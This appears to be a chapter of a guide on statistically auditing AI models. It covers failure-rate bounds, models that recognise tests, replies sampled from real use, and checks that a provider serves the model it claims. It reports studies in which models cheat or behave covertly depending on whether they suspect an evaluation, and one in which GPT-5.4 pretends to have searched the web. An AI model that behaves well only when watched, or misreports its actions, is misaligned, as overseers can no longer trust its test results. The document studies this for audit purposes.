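Suppose the auditor submits 3,000 randomly chosen applications to the lender's model and finds no unjustified refusals. The true rate of unjustified refusals could still be above zero, but the auditor can calculate an upper limit for it at a chosen confidence level. That limit applies only to applications like those in the sample. With a language model, the auditor must also consider whether the model behaved well because it recognised the test.

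### The rule of three

If a model fails on a share p of inputs, the probability that n independent random inputs all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor wants the largest p that would still give a clean result 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 clean queries, the failure rate could still be as high as about 0.1%, at 95% confidence (statisticians call this the rule of three). At that rate, a model used ten million times a day would fail about 10,000 times a day.

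| Clean random queries | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Failures a day at ten million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 10 |

The auditor would need 30 million clean queries, or three days of real traffic, to rule out more than one failure a day. The rule also applies to matched pairs. If changing the applicant's sex alters none of 1,000 decisions, it could still alter up to 0.3% of decisions in the population.

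The limit is one-sided because a failure rate can't be below zero. For 3,000 queries, a two-sided interval like those used earlier for test scores would extend up to 0.12%.

The rule assumes independent queries. If an auditor generates 3,000 prompts from 50 templates, and the model treats all prompts from one template alike, the sample is effectively 50 queries and the limit is 6% instead of 0.1%. The rule also assumes that the grader catches every failure. If the grader catches only 80% of them, the auditor has to divide the limit by 0.8, which raises a limit of 0.1% to 0.125%.

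A clean adaptive search gives no such limit, because the auditor didn't sample from the population. It shows only that this auditor, with this many queries, found nothing. That result is more reassuring if the auditor is skilled, and skill can be tested. The lender could supply ten versions of its model, each with a hidden unfair rule, and the auditor could see how many the search uncovers. Anthropic did something similar when it checked Bloom on models instructed to behave oddly. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, though, so a good score is only moderate evidence that the auditor would find natural faults.

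### Conditions rare in testing and common in use

Many failures occur only under some condition that few inputs meet. If a share ε of inputs meet it, an auditor who wants to meet it at least once with probability 1 − η needs about

m = ln(1/η)/ε

random queries. This is the rule of three's equation solved for the number of queries. For a condition met once in 10,000 inputs, a 95% chance takes about 30,000 queries and a 99% chance about 46,000. Meeting the condition may not be enough, either. If the model fails on only one in ten of the inputs that meet it, the auditor needs about 300,000 queries for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. An auditor who already suspects the condition can select or write inputs that meet it, so these numbers matter mainly for conditions nobody has thought of.

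The problem is worse if the condition becomes common after the audit. Suppose the lender's model misreads incomes paid in a foreign currency and wrongly refuses every applicant who has one. When the auditor draws the sample, only one applicant in 10,000 has such an income. The lender then opens branches near a border, where 30% of applicants are paid in a foreign currency.

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) analyses this situation. The model has a hidden switch that is on for at most a fraction ε of test inputs but at least a fraction δ of inputs in deployment. When the switch is off, the model's outputs are identical to a safe model's. When it is on, the average loss changes by L. If an unjustified refusal counts as a loss of 1 and anything else as 0, the border example has ε = 0.0001, δ = 0.3 and L = 1.

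The auditor has to estimate the failure rate in use without knowing whether the model is the faulty one, with a rate of 30%, or a sound one, with a rate of zero. If none of the m test inputs includes a foreign income, both models give the same answers, so the auditor must give both the same estimate. An estimate of 15% is 15 points off either way, and any other estimate is further off for one of the two. The chance that the sample misses the condition is (1 − ε)^m. Srivastava proves that for at least one of the models, the auditor's expected error is at least

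(δL/4) · (1 − ε)^m

With 3,000 random queries, this comes to 0.075 × 0.74, or about 5.6 percentage points. The rule of three gave a limit of 0.1% for the same number of clean queries. Both figures are right, because the rule of three describes the applicants at the time of the audit and Srivastava's bound describes the applicants at the border. With 30,000 queries, the bound falls to 0.4 points because the sample will probably contain a foreign income. Even then, the auditor can't estimate the rate in use without finding out how many future applicants will have foreign incomes.

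Srivastava's bound for adaptive queries is much weaker:

(εL/4) · (1 − mε)

In the same example it is about 0.002 percentage points. The proof scatters the faulty inputs at random over all possible inputs, so every new query has the same chance ε of hitting one, however the auditor chooses it. But these inputs are on average just as rare in use as in testing, so the fault can't do much harm. The theorem therefore doesn't show that an auditor who chooses inputs will miss a failure that is common in use. In Srivastava's stronger impossibility result, the failure occurs on every input in use and no efficient auditor can find it by querying, but the result relies on unproven cryptographic assumptions and on keeping a secret from the auditor.

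These results concern models built to be as hard to audit as possible, and Srivastava notes that they don't imply that typical trained models contain such switches. But ordinary changes in use can have the same effect. Srivastava's example is a self-driving car tested on few snowy roads and then sold to someone who lives where it always snows. Comparing recent inputs with the sample can reveal such a change, just as it can show when a fixed test set is out of date.

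### Models that recognise a test

A model might also behave well only when it recognises a test, in which case a clean set of test inputs would include none of the inputs on which it fails. Researchers call recognising a test "evaluation awareness". Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, examine both a model's ability to tell a test from real use and its tendency to do so.

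A model's ability and propensity can differ widely. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured several signs of awareness in OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They compared real ChatGPT conversations with a range of tests, including tests for scheming (covertly pursuing goals that nobody gave the model).

| Sign of awareness | Real conversations | Scheming tests | SWE-Bench, a programming test |
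|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, shown the record afterwards and asked, calls it an evaluation | 5.4% | 99.99% | 100% |
| The model's own reasoning says that it is in an alignment evaluation | 0.018% | 26.8% | 0% |
| The model's own reasoning discusses how it is being overseen | 0.12% | 61.9% | 29.1% |

GPT-5.2 could thus identify nearly every test when asked, but it mentioned being in an alignment evaluation far less often while working. An alignment evaluation checks whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports a more recent test of this kind. In 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

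The 96% figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 behaved differently in those cases, since a model can consider that it may be under test and still act as it otherwise would. The figure should also be compared with the rate in ordinary use. If a model suspected a test just as often in real conversations, the suspicion alone could not make its test results misleading.

Experiments that change what a model believes about its situation give more direct evidence. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied long tasks in which an agent has to decide how to respond to a warning, restriction or obstacle. Telling the agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured made a large one. Correct and incorrect descriptions of what was measured moved the success rate in opposite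 directions.

All six models also did worse in the evaluations than in comparable real use. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated the wrong purpose for the evaluation. An auditor therefore can't assume that awareness of being evaluated always makes a model look safer than it is.

Models sometimes behave better when they can tell they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with an obvious way to cheat. Adding a line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the cheating rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%. The rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 hardly cheated in most of the other traps, but it did cheat on an ordinary programming task with an exploitable flaw. peralice calls the results very tentative, and the comparison with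 and without the extra line covers a single task. Auditors should still worry about this pattern, because Fable 5.2 would have had a nearly clean result on a set of recognisable traps.

Vishwarupe and colleagues describe another experiment, by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. Suppressing a model's reasoning about being tested made covert behaviour more common, and adding such reasoning made it less common.

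A model's awareness that it is being tested weakens a clean result more than it weakens a failure. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model reasoned that the situation was simulated.

### The Evaluation Differential

To find out whether recognition matters for a particular claim, the auditor can run the same tasks under test-like and use-like conditions. Vishwarupe and colleagues call the difference the Evaluation Differential, or ED:

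ED = P_T − P_D

Here P_T is how often the behaviour occurs under test-like conditions, and P_D is how often it occurs under conditions that resemble real use. Each behaviour has its own ED. For example, a model might refuse dangerous requests equally often in both settings but cheat on programming tasks only when its work seems unlikely to be checked.

For a coding agent, the test-like version of a task might be an exam question with a scoring rule. The use-like version might be a message from a developer with the usual clutter of an unfinished project. The auditor proceeds roughly as follows:

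1. Write down the claim, the behaviour it concerns and any limit.
2. Prepare both versions of each task, keeping the difficulty the same.
3. Ask people who don't know which version is which to sort them, and list the features that gave the tests away.
4. Run both versions on the same model and score them by the same rule.
5. Calculate the difference, with a bootstrap interval.
6. Remove the suspicious features one at a time to see which of them produce the difference.

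Even if people can't tell the versions apart in the third step, the model may still be able to, because it can detect features that people miss.

The result determines how much of the original claim survives. Vishwarupe and colleagues sort claims into four classes.

| Class | Claim based on the test | Finding about ED | What the auditor can still claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | "The model can do this" | Any | The model did this under the test conditions |
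| Degraded | "The model does this in 5% of cases" | A real difference, perhaps of unknown direction | The rate was 5% in the test; the rate in use may be higher or lower |
| Inverted | "The model does this in at most 10% of cases" | A difference large enough to break the limit in use | The rate stayed within the limit in the test only |
| Undetermined | Any | Nobody could measure it | A weaker claim, with a note of what evidence would settle it |

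Their example of an inverted claim is a model that schemes in 5% of test cases, where the limit for real use is 10%. If other evidence puts the ED at −20 percentage points, the rate in use is 5 − (−20) = 25%, so the model passes the test but exceeds the limit in use. A degraded claim can still support a one-sided bound if the direction of the difference is known. For instance, if the test makes bad behaviour more likely than real use does, the rate in the test is an upper bound on the rate in use.

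After a clean test, the estimate of P_T is zero, so the estimated ED depends only on the use-like runs. Suppose the auditor finds no failures in 3,000 test-like runs and 12 in 3,000 use-like runs. The estimated ED is −0.4 points, and the auditor must reject a claim that the failure rate in use stays below 0.1%. If neither set contains a failure, the ED could still be between about −0.12 and +0.12 points.

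The method's main weakness is that the use-like runs are still part of a test. If a model recognises both versions as tests, the measured ED may be close to zero even though the model behaves differently with real users. The choice of use-like conditions also affects the result, and Vishwarupe and colleagues warn that a provider who makes that choice alone could be approving its own claims.

Vishwarupe and colleagues have so far applied the method only to published incidents. One was a test of destructive coding, where Anthropic found internal signs of test recognition in about 16% of cases, compared with under 1% of real conversations. Nobody had measured whether the model's behaviour also differed, so they withhold judgement on the claim about real use until someone does.

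### Realistic inputs and samples from real use

Some of the cues that let a model recognise a test are easy to remove. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 identified tests largely by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py, and these can be rewritten as ordinary requests. Souly and colleagues go further and build whole scenarios in which the model works as a research assistant inside an AI company and has a chance to sabotage safety research.

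Agents are harder to test realistically because they use tools, and the tools' replies also have to look real. Williams and colleagues used a second model to simulate the tools in coding tasks, giving it the record of the original task, a copy of the code, a database of past tool replies and read-only access to network services. A judge model then had to choose which of two runs was real. It chose the simulated run as the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% when the simulating model lacked this extra material. A more capable model might still notice a difference that this judge missed.

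The auditor can sample from real use instead of imitating it. For the lender, this means running the new model on last month's applications. For a chatbot, Williams and colleagues take a past conversation without identifying details, cut it off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply. Graders then count how often each kind of misbehaviour occurs. GPT-5.2 classed 5.1% of these simulated conversations as evaluations, close to the 5.4% for real ones.

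Williams and colleagues checked the forecasts against about 1.3 million conversations that took place after four releases. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rate. For categories of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half, the forecasts got the direction right 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, however, they were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, and they helped mainly where the rates had changed.

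The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated and real software. An interval based only on the number of conversations would not have accounted for those differences.

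Sampling from real use largely fixes the mismatch between test inputs and real ones, as long as people keep using the model in the same way. Past conversations don't show how they will use a new feature. Sampling can also miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of one million.

Outside auditors generally can't get the private conversations this method needs, as OpenAI acknowledges, so Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. That is good enough for a rough estimate of a chatbot's failure rate, but nobody has shown that it works for agents. Providers don't rely on this method alone; OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists it alongside fixed tests, monitoring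 and adversarial auditing.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A language model's output is partly random, so a prompt that the model refuses once may still get a harmful answer one time in 10,000. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these small probabilities to predict failures that a test is too small to show.

They call the probability that a prompt produces the bad behaviour its elicitation probability. They measure it for each prompt in a test, look at the highest values, and work out how the highest value grows as the number of prompts increases. Write Q(n) for the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n reaches. Their method assumes that, for large n,

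−log Q(n) = C · n^(−k)

where C and k are constants that they estimate from the ten highest values in the test.

For example, suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. If the exponent keeps halving with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, one prompt in 10,000 will reach 10⁻², and one in 100,000 will reach 10⁻¹. A test with 1,000 prompts and one reply to each would almost certainly be clean, but a user who sends 100,000 such prompts is forecast to send one that elicits the behaviour in about one reply in ten.

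Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, down to 100 prompts, 72% were. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, which would lead an auditor to underestimate the risk. Some were far off, and the average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50.

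Most of these experiments measured the probability of one harmful sentence. This is quick to compute but misses replies that give the same instructions in different words. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled each prompt at least 100 times and counted any reply that contained a telltale keyword, and the average error was only a factor of about 1.5.

The method accounts for the difference in scale between a test and real use, but it assumes that the prompts in both come from the same distribution. That assumption fails when people adapt their prompts to the model's answers, or when the model behaves differently because it detects a test. Drawing the test prompts from real conversations would help more with test detection than with adaptive prompting.

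The auditor also needs the probabilities of the model's outputs, which requires either grey-box access or enough queries to estimate them by repeating each prompt. Sampling 1,000 prompts 100 times each takes 100,000 queries. If the auditor sent 100,000 different prompts instead and got no failures, the rule of three would put the failure rate below 0.003%. New prompts give a tighter bound on the average failure rate, but repetition is better for estimating how dangerous the worst prompt could be. The method doesn't work on a deterministic loan model, because every elicitation probability is either 0 or 1 and a clean test produces only zeros.

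## Checking that the answers come from the model in use

Scores and query results are evidence about the model the public uses only if that model produced the answers, and auditors often have to take the provider's word that it did. The provider may have submitted a different model for testing, changed the model afterwards, or altered some of the answers during the audit.

### Another model, a later model or altered answers

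In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a language model whose weights anyone can download. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a website that ranks chatbots by asking people which of two replies they prefer. The score belonged to an "experimental chat version", not to the downloadable model. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

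In the more than 2,000 comparisons that LMArena published, the experimental version wrote longer replies with more formatting and frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The downloadable version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it. Heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena's rules did not expressly forbid customised versions and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. The experimental version's score was probably accurate, but it was poor evidence about the model Meta released. When the weights are public, an auditor can avoid this problem by downloading them and rerunning the test.

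A provider can also change a model after an honest test. If the lender's auditor tests the loan model in January and the lender retrains it in March, the finding covers only the January model. A model can even change during a study. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) mentions a 2020 study of polarisation on Facebook during which the algorithm changed without notice.

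Their example of interference with the answers is Meta's Ad Library, a public tool for searching advertisements. According to a 2025 Reuters report they cite, Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to search for scams, ran the same searches, and deleted the scam advertisements it found. The regulators then saw fewer scam advertisements, although Meta had not paid for systematic checks. A provider that recognises an auditor's queries could similarly alter a model's answers to them.

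### How few answers a provider has to change

Suppose an auditor sends the lender 400 applications, half from men and half from women, and women's approval rate is too low by 1 percentage point. Each woman's refusal that the lender changes to an approval raises the women's rate by 1/200, or half a point. Two changed answers are therefore enough to pass. In general, Godinot and colleagues prove that the provider must change at least

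(true gap − permitted gap) × size of the smaller group

answers, rounded up. For the lender's 1,000 old files, with a 10-point gap, a 5-point limit and 400 women, this comes to 20. Cheating is easier when one group is small. If only 40 of the 400 applicants were women, a single changed answer would move their approval rate by 2.5 points.

An auditor can set a trap by including some inputs whose answers it already knows. For example, volunteers could apply through the lender's website before the audit, and the auditor could then send the same applications again. If the provider changes m of n answers, the auditor already knows k of them, and q is the chance that the provider fails to recognise a known item as a trap, then

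chance of detection = 1 − (1 − q · m/n)^k

With two changed answers out of 400, and 50 known answers that the provider can't recognise (q = 1), this is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰, or about 22%. If q is 0.8, it falls to about 18%. For a 95% chance of catching at least one of the two changes, the auditor would have to know about 310 of the 400 answers beforehand, and would then have little reason to ask for answers they mostly already had. The check works better when a larger share of the answers has changed. If the lender changed 20 answers out of 1,000, 50 known answers would catch it about 64% of the time.

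A mismatch is strong evidence of tampering only if the model always gives the same answer to the same input and has not changed since the auditor collected the known answers. The auditor should therefore collect them shortly before the audit.

### Hiding which answers count

Godinot and colleagues designed a protocol that stops the provider from concentrating its changes on the items the auditor will score. It has three steps:

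1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large set of candidate inputs, such as 2,000 applications.
2. The provider runs its model on all of them, stores the answers in a table, and sends the auditor a cryptographic digest that fixes the table's contents.
3. The auditor picks 400 of the applications at random, retrieves only those answers, and calculates the gap from them.

The auditor retrieves the answers using private information retrieval. It encrypts a list that has a 1 at the position it wants and a 0 everywhere else. The provider multiplies its table by the encrypted list, which it can't read, and returns an encrypted result that only the auditor can decrypt. The provider therefore doesn't learn which answers the auditor took. A further proof lets the auditor check that the answers came from the table fixed by the digest.

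Godinot and colleagues tested the protocol on three datasets with a provider that wanted to hide half of its gap. The auditor scored half of the candidate set and already knew 50 answers.

| Dataset and groups compared | Changes in an ordinary audit | Changes with hidden questions | Detection in an ordinary audit | Detection with hidden questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card customers, by gender | 38 of 6,750 | 152 of 13,500 | 20% | 36% |
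| COMPAS criminal records, by race | 39 of 1,389 | 156 of 2,778 | 68% | 90% |
| HateDay social media posts, by language | 7 of 18,225 | 26 of 36,450 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The improvement depends on how cautious the provider is. Since the provider can't tell which answers count, it has to bring the gap in the whole candidate set well below the limit to be confident of passing. The figures for hidden questions apply to a provider that removes the gap altogether. A less cautious provider might bring the gap down only to the limit. It would then change the same share of answers as in an ordinary audit, and the auditor would be no more likely to catch it, but it would pass only about half the time. The protocol's most dependable benefit is that a provider can't make a few changes and be sure of passing.

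Retrieving the answers takes little time and data. With a table of 128 kibibytes, which has room for about a million yes-or-no answers, each retrieval took about 1 millisecond and 8 kibibytes of data, excluding the initial setup. With a table of 8 gibibytes, it took 3.6 seconds and 2.4 mebibytes. The provider also has to run its model on every candidate input, which takes little compute for a loan model but could take a lot for an agent that works for hours on each task.

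The provider still knows the candidate set, so it could answer every question in it with a fairer model than the one its customers use. The auditor can detect this only through the known answers. The provider could instead run the model on encrypted inputs, which would hide the questions completely. Godinot and colleagues consider this impractical for most audits because a neural network would need encrypted calculations at every layer, while retrieving an answer from the table needs only one.

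### Comparing a service with a reference model

Known answers are less useful for checking a language model because the same model can give different replies to the same prompt. The auditor can instead compare many replies from the service with many from a reference copy of the model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) turns this comparison into a statistical test.

They sent 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a passage from Wikipedia, and collected about ten replies per prompt from each source. The test measures the similarity of two replies to the same prompt by how many positions contain the same token (a word or part of a word). It then calculates

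distance = average similarity within the reference + average similarity within the service − 2 × average similarity between them

If the average similarity is 0.30 within each source but only 0.25 between them, the distance is 0.10. To find out whether chance could explain this, the auditor pools all the replies, then repeatedly splits them at random into two groups and recalculates the distance. If the real distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the auditor concludes that the two sources differ. An identical service will fail this test about 5% of the time.

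Providers can save money by quantising a model, which means storing its weights with fewer digits. Some also add a watermark, a slight bias in the choice of words that lets them recognise the text later. The test detected changes of these kinds with a median probability of 77.4%, but it was much less likely to detect a change when the provider had only halved the precision of the weights. A version that compared characters instead of tokens always detected a swap between two models, except for some pairs within the Llama family, such as the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, which it distinguished in 75% of trials.

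Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024, spending less than $1 on each. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had released, whereas false alarms alone would account for one or two. Some differed from those weights more than a different model would have. A software error in how a service chooses words can also change its replies, so these results don't prove dishonesty.

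An auditor can also use replies from the same service at an earlier date as the reference, to check whether the model has changed since the audit. To check for special treatment during an audit, the auditor can send the same prompts with the same settings through its own account and an ordinary customer's account, then compare the replies.

Later methods use shorter answers. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) relies on language models being bad at picking random numbers. Each model picks certain numbers too often, and these numbers differ between models, so many one-token answers can help identify a model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) examines relays, which are resellers that pass customers' requests on to a model. Its test needs five prompts and 250 requests per audit, and it detected most substitutions across 240 pairs of models. But it can also reject a service that runs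 the right model with different settings.

### Allowing for honest differences in deployment

Such false alarms are a serious problem for an auditor who may have to defend the finding in court. *API-TAIL* (2026) lists some settings that providers choose, usually without documenting them, including the temperature, the system prompt and the software that runs the model. If a test uses a single reference, a difference in any of these settings can look like a different model.

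Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CertClaim*, measured how often tests wrongly reject a genuine model with coding agents. They ran the genuine Qwen3.5-27B model in nine configurations that its provider could legitimately use. When they switched off the model's reasoning, model equality testing and two other methods wrongly rejected the service in every audit.

Collecting more data makes this worse, because harmless differences are easier to detect in a larger sample. When Lu and colleagues compared services only with the default configuration, the average rate of false accusations rose from 23.7% with one batch of tasks to 37.0% with four. Making the test more lenient doesn't help either, since some settings used by honest services changed the model's behaviour more than a cheaper 4-bit version did. A threshold lenient enough to clear the honest services caught only 26.3% of substitutes.

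CertClaim therefore includes the permitted settings in the claim. The auditor lists them, runs the genuine model in each, and gives the service similar coding tasks. The auditor then compares several kinds of evidence, such as the order of the agent's steps, the amount of text it writes and its answers to separate test prompts. The auditor rejects the provider's claim only if no single permitted setting can explain all the evidence.

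All the evidence should have to match a single setting, because a substitute might work like the genuine model in one setting and answer test prompts like it in another. Lu and colleagues caught 66.7% of attempts to pass off the 4-bit Qwen model in a permitted configuration when each kind of evidence could match a different setting, and all of them when one setting had to match all the evidence.

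Across 18 combinations of model, agent software and task set, CertClaim detected an average of 97% of substitutes when the threshold allowed 1% false accusations. Lu and colleagues also report that it was valid in all 18 at the 5% level, but their definition of "valid" allows for sampling error, and the measured rate of false accusations reached 7.1% in one case. An auditor who needs a firm limit of 5% should run more trials with the genuine model before relying on CertClaim. It also missed many models made by blending the genuine model's weights with those of a closely related model.

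*API-TAIL* notes that providers can make detection difficult, and still save money, by sending only a small share of requests to the substitute. When half the traffic went to a substitute, CertClaim detected it with one batch of tasks in 88.3% to 100% of audits, depending on which model the provider claimed to use. When a quarter did, the range was 70.8% to 100%.

A provider that recognises the test prompts can also use the genuine model to answer them. When a provider did this for half the prompts, detection of the 4-bit Qwen model fell to 15%. Providers may also be able to recognise whole audit sessions. A simple text classifier trained on ten leaked audits identified at least 99.6% of audits that used invented tasks, with a 1% false alarm rate. It identified at most 1.1% of audits whose tasks came from real software projects. Auditors should therefore draw tasks from the kind of work customers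 send.

The reference for a closed model, such as one of OpenAI's, has to come from the developer's own service. The comparison can therefore show that a reseller is passing on the same model, but not that the developer is running the model it describes.

### Commitments, proofs and trusted hardware

To link individual answers to one model without relying on statistical resemblance, an auditor can start with the kind of commitment that Luck and colleagues recommend. Before the auditor draws the test data, the lender publishes a hash computed from the model file and a secret number. If a dispute arises, the lender can show both to an independent expert, who recalculates the hash. This shows whether the lender has swapped the file, but not whether that file produced a particular decision.

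A zero-knowledge proof adds the missing connection. In a system such as the one Waiwitlikhit and colleagues built, the process for a loan decision would be roughly as follows:

1. The lender publishes a commitment to its model.
2. The auditor sends an application.
3. The lender runs the model and records the calculation in a large table of numbers, with fixed rules that connect the entries. One rule might require an entry to be the product of two others.
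4. Software condenses the table into a short proof that every rule holds and that the weights in the table match the commitment.
5. The auditor checks the proof against the application, the decision and the commitment, without seeing the weights.

If the lender changed the decision or used different weights, at least one rule would fail, and producing a valid proof anyway would take an impossible amount of computation. The proof does reveal the model's architecture (how its layers fit together).

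The provider does nearly all the computation. For a small image classifier, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues needed between 47.5 and 328.3 seconds to prove one training step on a single image, depending on the numerical precision. Checking the proof took about 10 milliseconds. Proving a single answer takes less work than proving a training step, but a large language model performs far more arithmetic than this classifier.

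Proving only some of the answers takes less computation. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) checks a small fraction of requests to a language model and reports that this reduces the service's throughput by less than 1%. If a provider uses a cheaper model for 10% of requests, 30 random checks will include at least one of them about 96% of the time. The provider must not know in advance which requests the auditor will check, or it could run the genuine model only for those.

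Trusted hardware avoids most of the extra computation that proofs require. The provider loads the model into a sealed part of a processor that even the machine's owner can't read or alter. The processor calculates a hash of the program and model, runs them on the input, and signs the output and the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. The auditor checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the audited model. This is more practical for large models because the processor doesn't have to prove each calculation. But the auditor has to trust the manufacturer, and Godinot and colleagues add that the need for particular hardware limits where regulators can use the method.

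With either method, the provider could attach proofs or signatures to the audit answers and still use another model for customers. To rule this out, the lender would have to supply a proof or signature with every real decision, or let the auditor demand them for randomly chosen past decisions. Godinot and colleagues cite a 2025 scheme by Franzese and others that verifies fairness on the data a model receives in use.

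Lu and colleagues point out that these methods need the provider's cooperation, so ordinary customers can't use them. A regulator may be able to require that cooperation. An auditor who can see the model's activations may have another way to detect altered answers, as Goyal and colleagues' simulation suggested.

### Letting the provider do most of the evaluation

Once the provider has committed to a fixed model, it can also do most of the expensive work of evaluating that model. Suppose a chatbot provider claims that 20% of its replies to medical questions contain an error, and only a doctor can identify the errors. The auditor might decide to accept the claim if the true rate is within 1 percentage point of 20%, and to reject it if the true rate is more than 6 points away. The difference between these tolerances, here 5 points, is the tolerated gap, g.

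Couteau and colleagues prove that the provider then needs to evaluate on the order of 1/g² replies, and the auditor only about 1/g. Ignoring constants, that is 400 replies for the provider and 20 for the auditor when g = 0.05, and 10,000 and 100 when g = 0.01.

In the simplest version, the auditor sends 400 questions, and the provider has its doctors grade all the replies and returns every grade. The auditor checks that the average fits the claim, then has its own doctor regrade 20 replies chosen at random. To shift the average by 5 points, the provider would have to misreport at least 20 of the 400 grades, so each regraded reply has at least a 5% chance of revealing a false grade. The auditor would catch the misreporting about 64% of the time with 20 regraded replies, and about 95% of the time with 60. The full sample of 400 is needed because even honest grades of that many replies leave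 a margin of error of up to about 5 points.

The two sides' doctors may honestly disagree about some replies. Couteau and colleagues have a version of the method that allows for this if the average disagreement is less than half of g. If the doctors disagree on 1% of replies, the numbers rise from 400 and 20 to about 1,100 and 56, again ignoring constants. At 2.5%, the guarantee no longer holds. The two graders in the earlier example disagreed on 15% of replies, so the method would need a tolerated gap of more than 30 points to work for them. It therefore suits questions with fairly clear answers.

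If the questions come from real users, the auditor still has to collect about 1/g² of them, because a provider that collected them could choose easy ones. Couteau and colleagues prove that no exchange with the provider can reduce this number in general. If a public program generates the questions, the auditor needs to generate only about 1/g of them. The two sides can agree that a future lottery draw will determine which questions the program produces. The provider then evaluates the questions once, and any number of auditors can check the result.

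The result applies only to the generated questions. Suppose no event's probability differs by more than 1 percentage point between the generated and real populations. The overall error rate can then be off by at most 1 point. But for a group that makes up 5% of the generated population, Couteau and colleagues' bound allows the error rate to be off by up to 50 points. An auditor concerned with a small group should therefore prefer real questions, even though they take longer to collect.

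An auditor can receive valid proofs or honest grades and still have asked the wrong questions. The lender could commit to the two-threshold loan model, prove all 1,000 of its decisions on the old files, and use the same model for every customer. These valid proofs would not show that women need a higher income than men to get a loan.

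## When to ask for full model access

An auditor may draw a good sample, search hard for failures and confirm that the answers come from the model in use, yet still be unable to settle the claim. The outputs may not contain the evidence, or a failure may be too rare to find with a practical number of queries. Deeper access can help in both cases, but providers resist it, and experiments suggest that it often adds less than auditors hope. An auditor therefore does better to ask for the specific item needed to check the claim than for "full access".

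### What each further item adds

Output probabilities let an auditor measure how likely a reply is without waiting for it to appear. A language model produces text one token at a time, and the probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the four tokens of a harmful reply have probabilities of 0.1, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01, the model will produce it about once in a million runs. An auditor would need about three million runs for a 95% chance of seeing it, but could calculate its probability by running the model once on the prompt and reply together.

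Visible reasoning can show whether a model made a mistake deliberately or suspected a test. An auditor who can also edit the reasoning can find out whether the suspicion changed the model's behaviour. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that, in the experiment with OpenAI mentioned earlier, o3's covert behaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when reasoning about being tested was removed, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when it was inserted. Ordinary customers can't make these edits. A model may also recognise a test without writing it down. Apollo Research notes that the written reasoning of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview mentioned a test in 0.8% of cases, while the model's internal values showed signs of recognition in 6.5%.

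Gradients speed up a search for failures. Suppose a loan model takes 50 numerical fields and returns a score. An auditor who can only query the model has to change one field at a time to find out how each affects the score of one application, which takes 51 queries. With gradients, one extra pass through the model gives all 50 effects. The auditor can then change the application in the direction that lowers the score fastest, and repeat. Casper and colleagues point out that many black-box attacks are slow ways of estimating gradients. The method works less directly on text, because a word can't change by a small amount, so researchers use approximations. An auditor without access to a closed model's gradients can sometimes use those of a model with public weights to find an attack, then try it on the closed model. Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from this approach.

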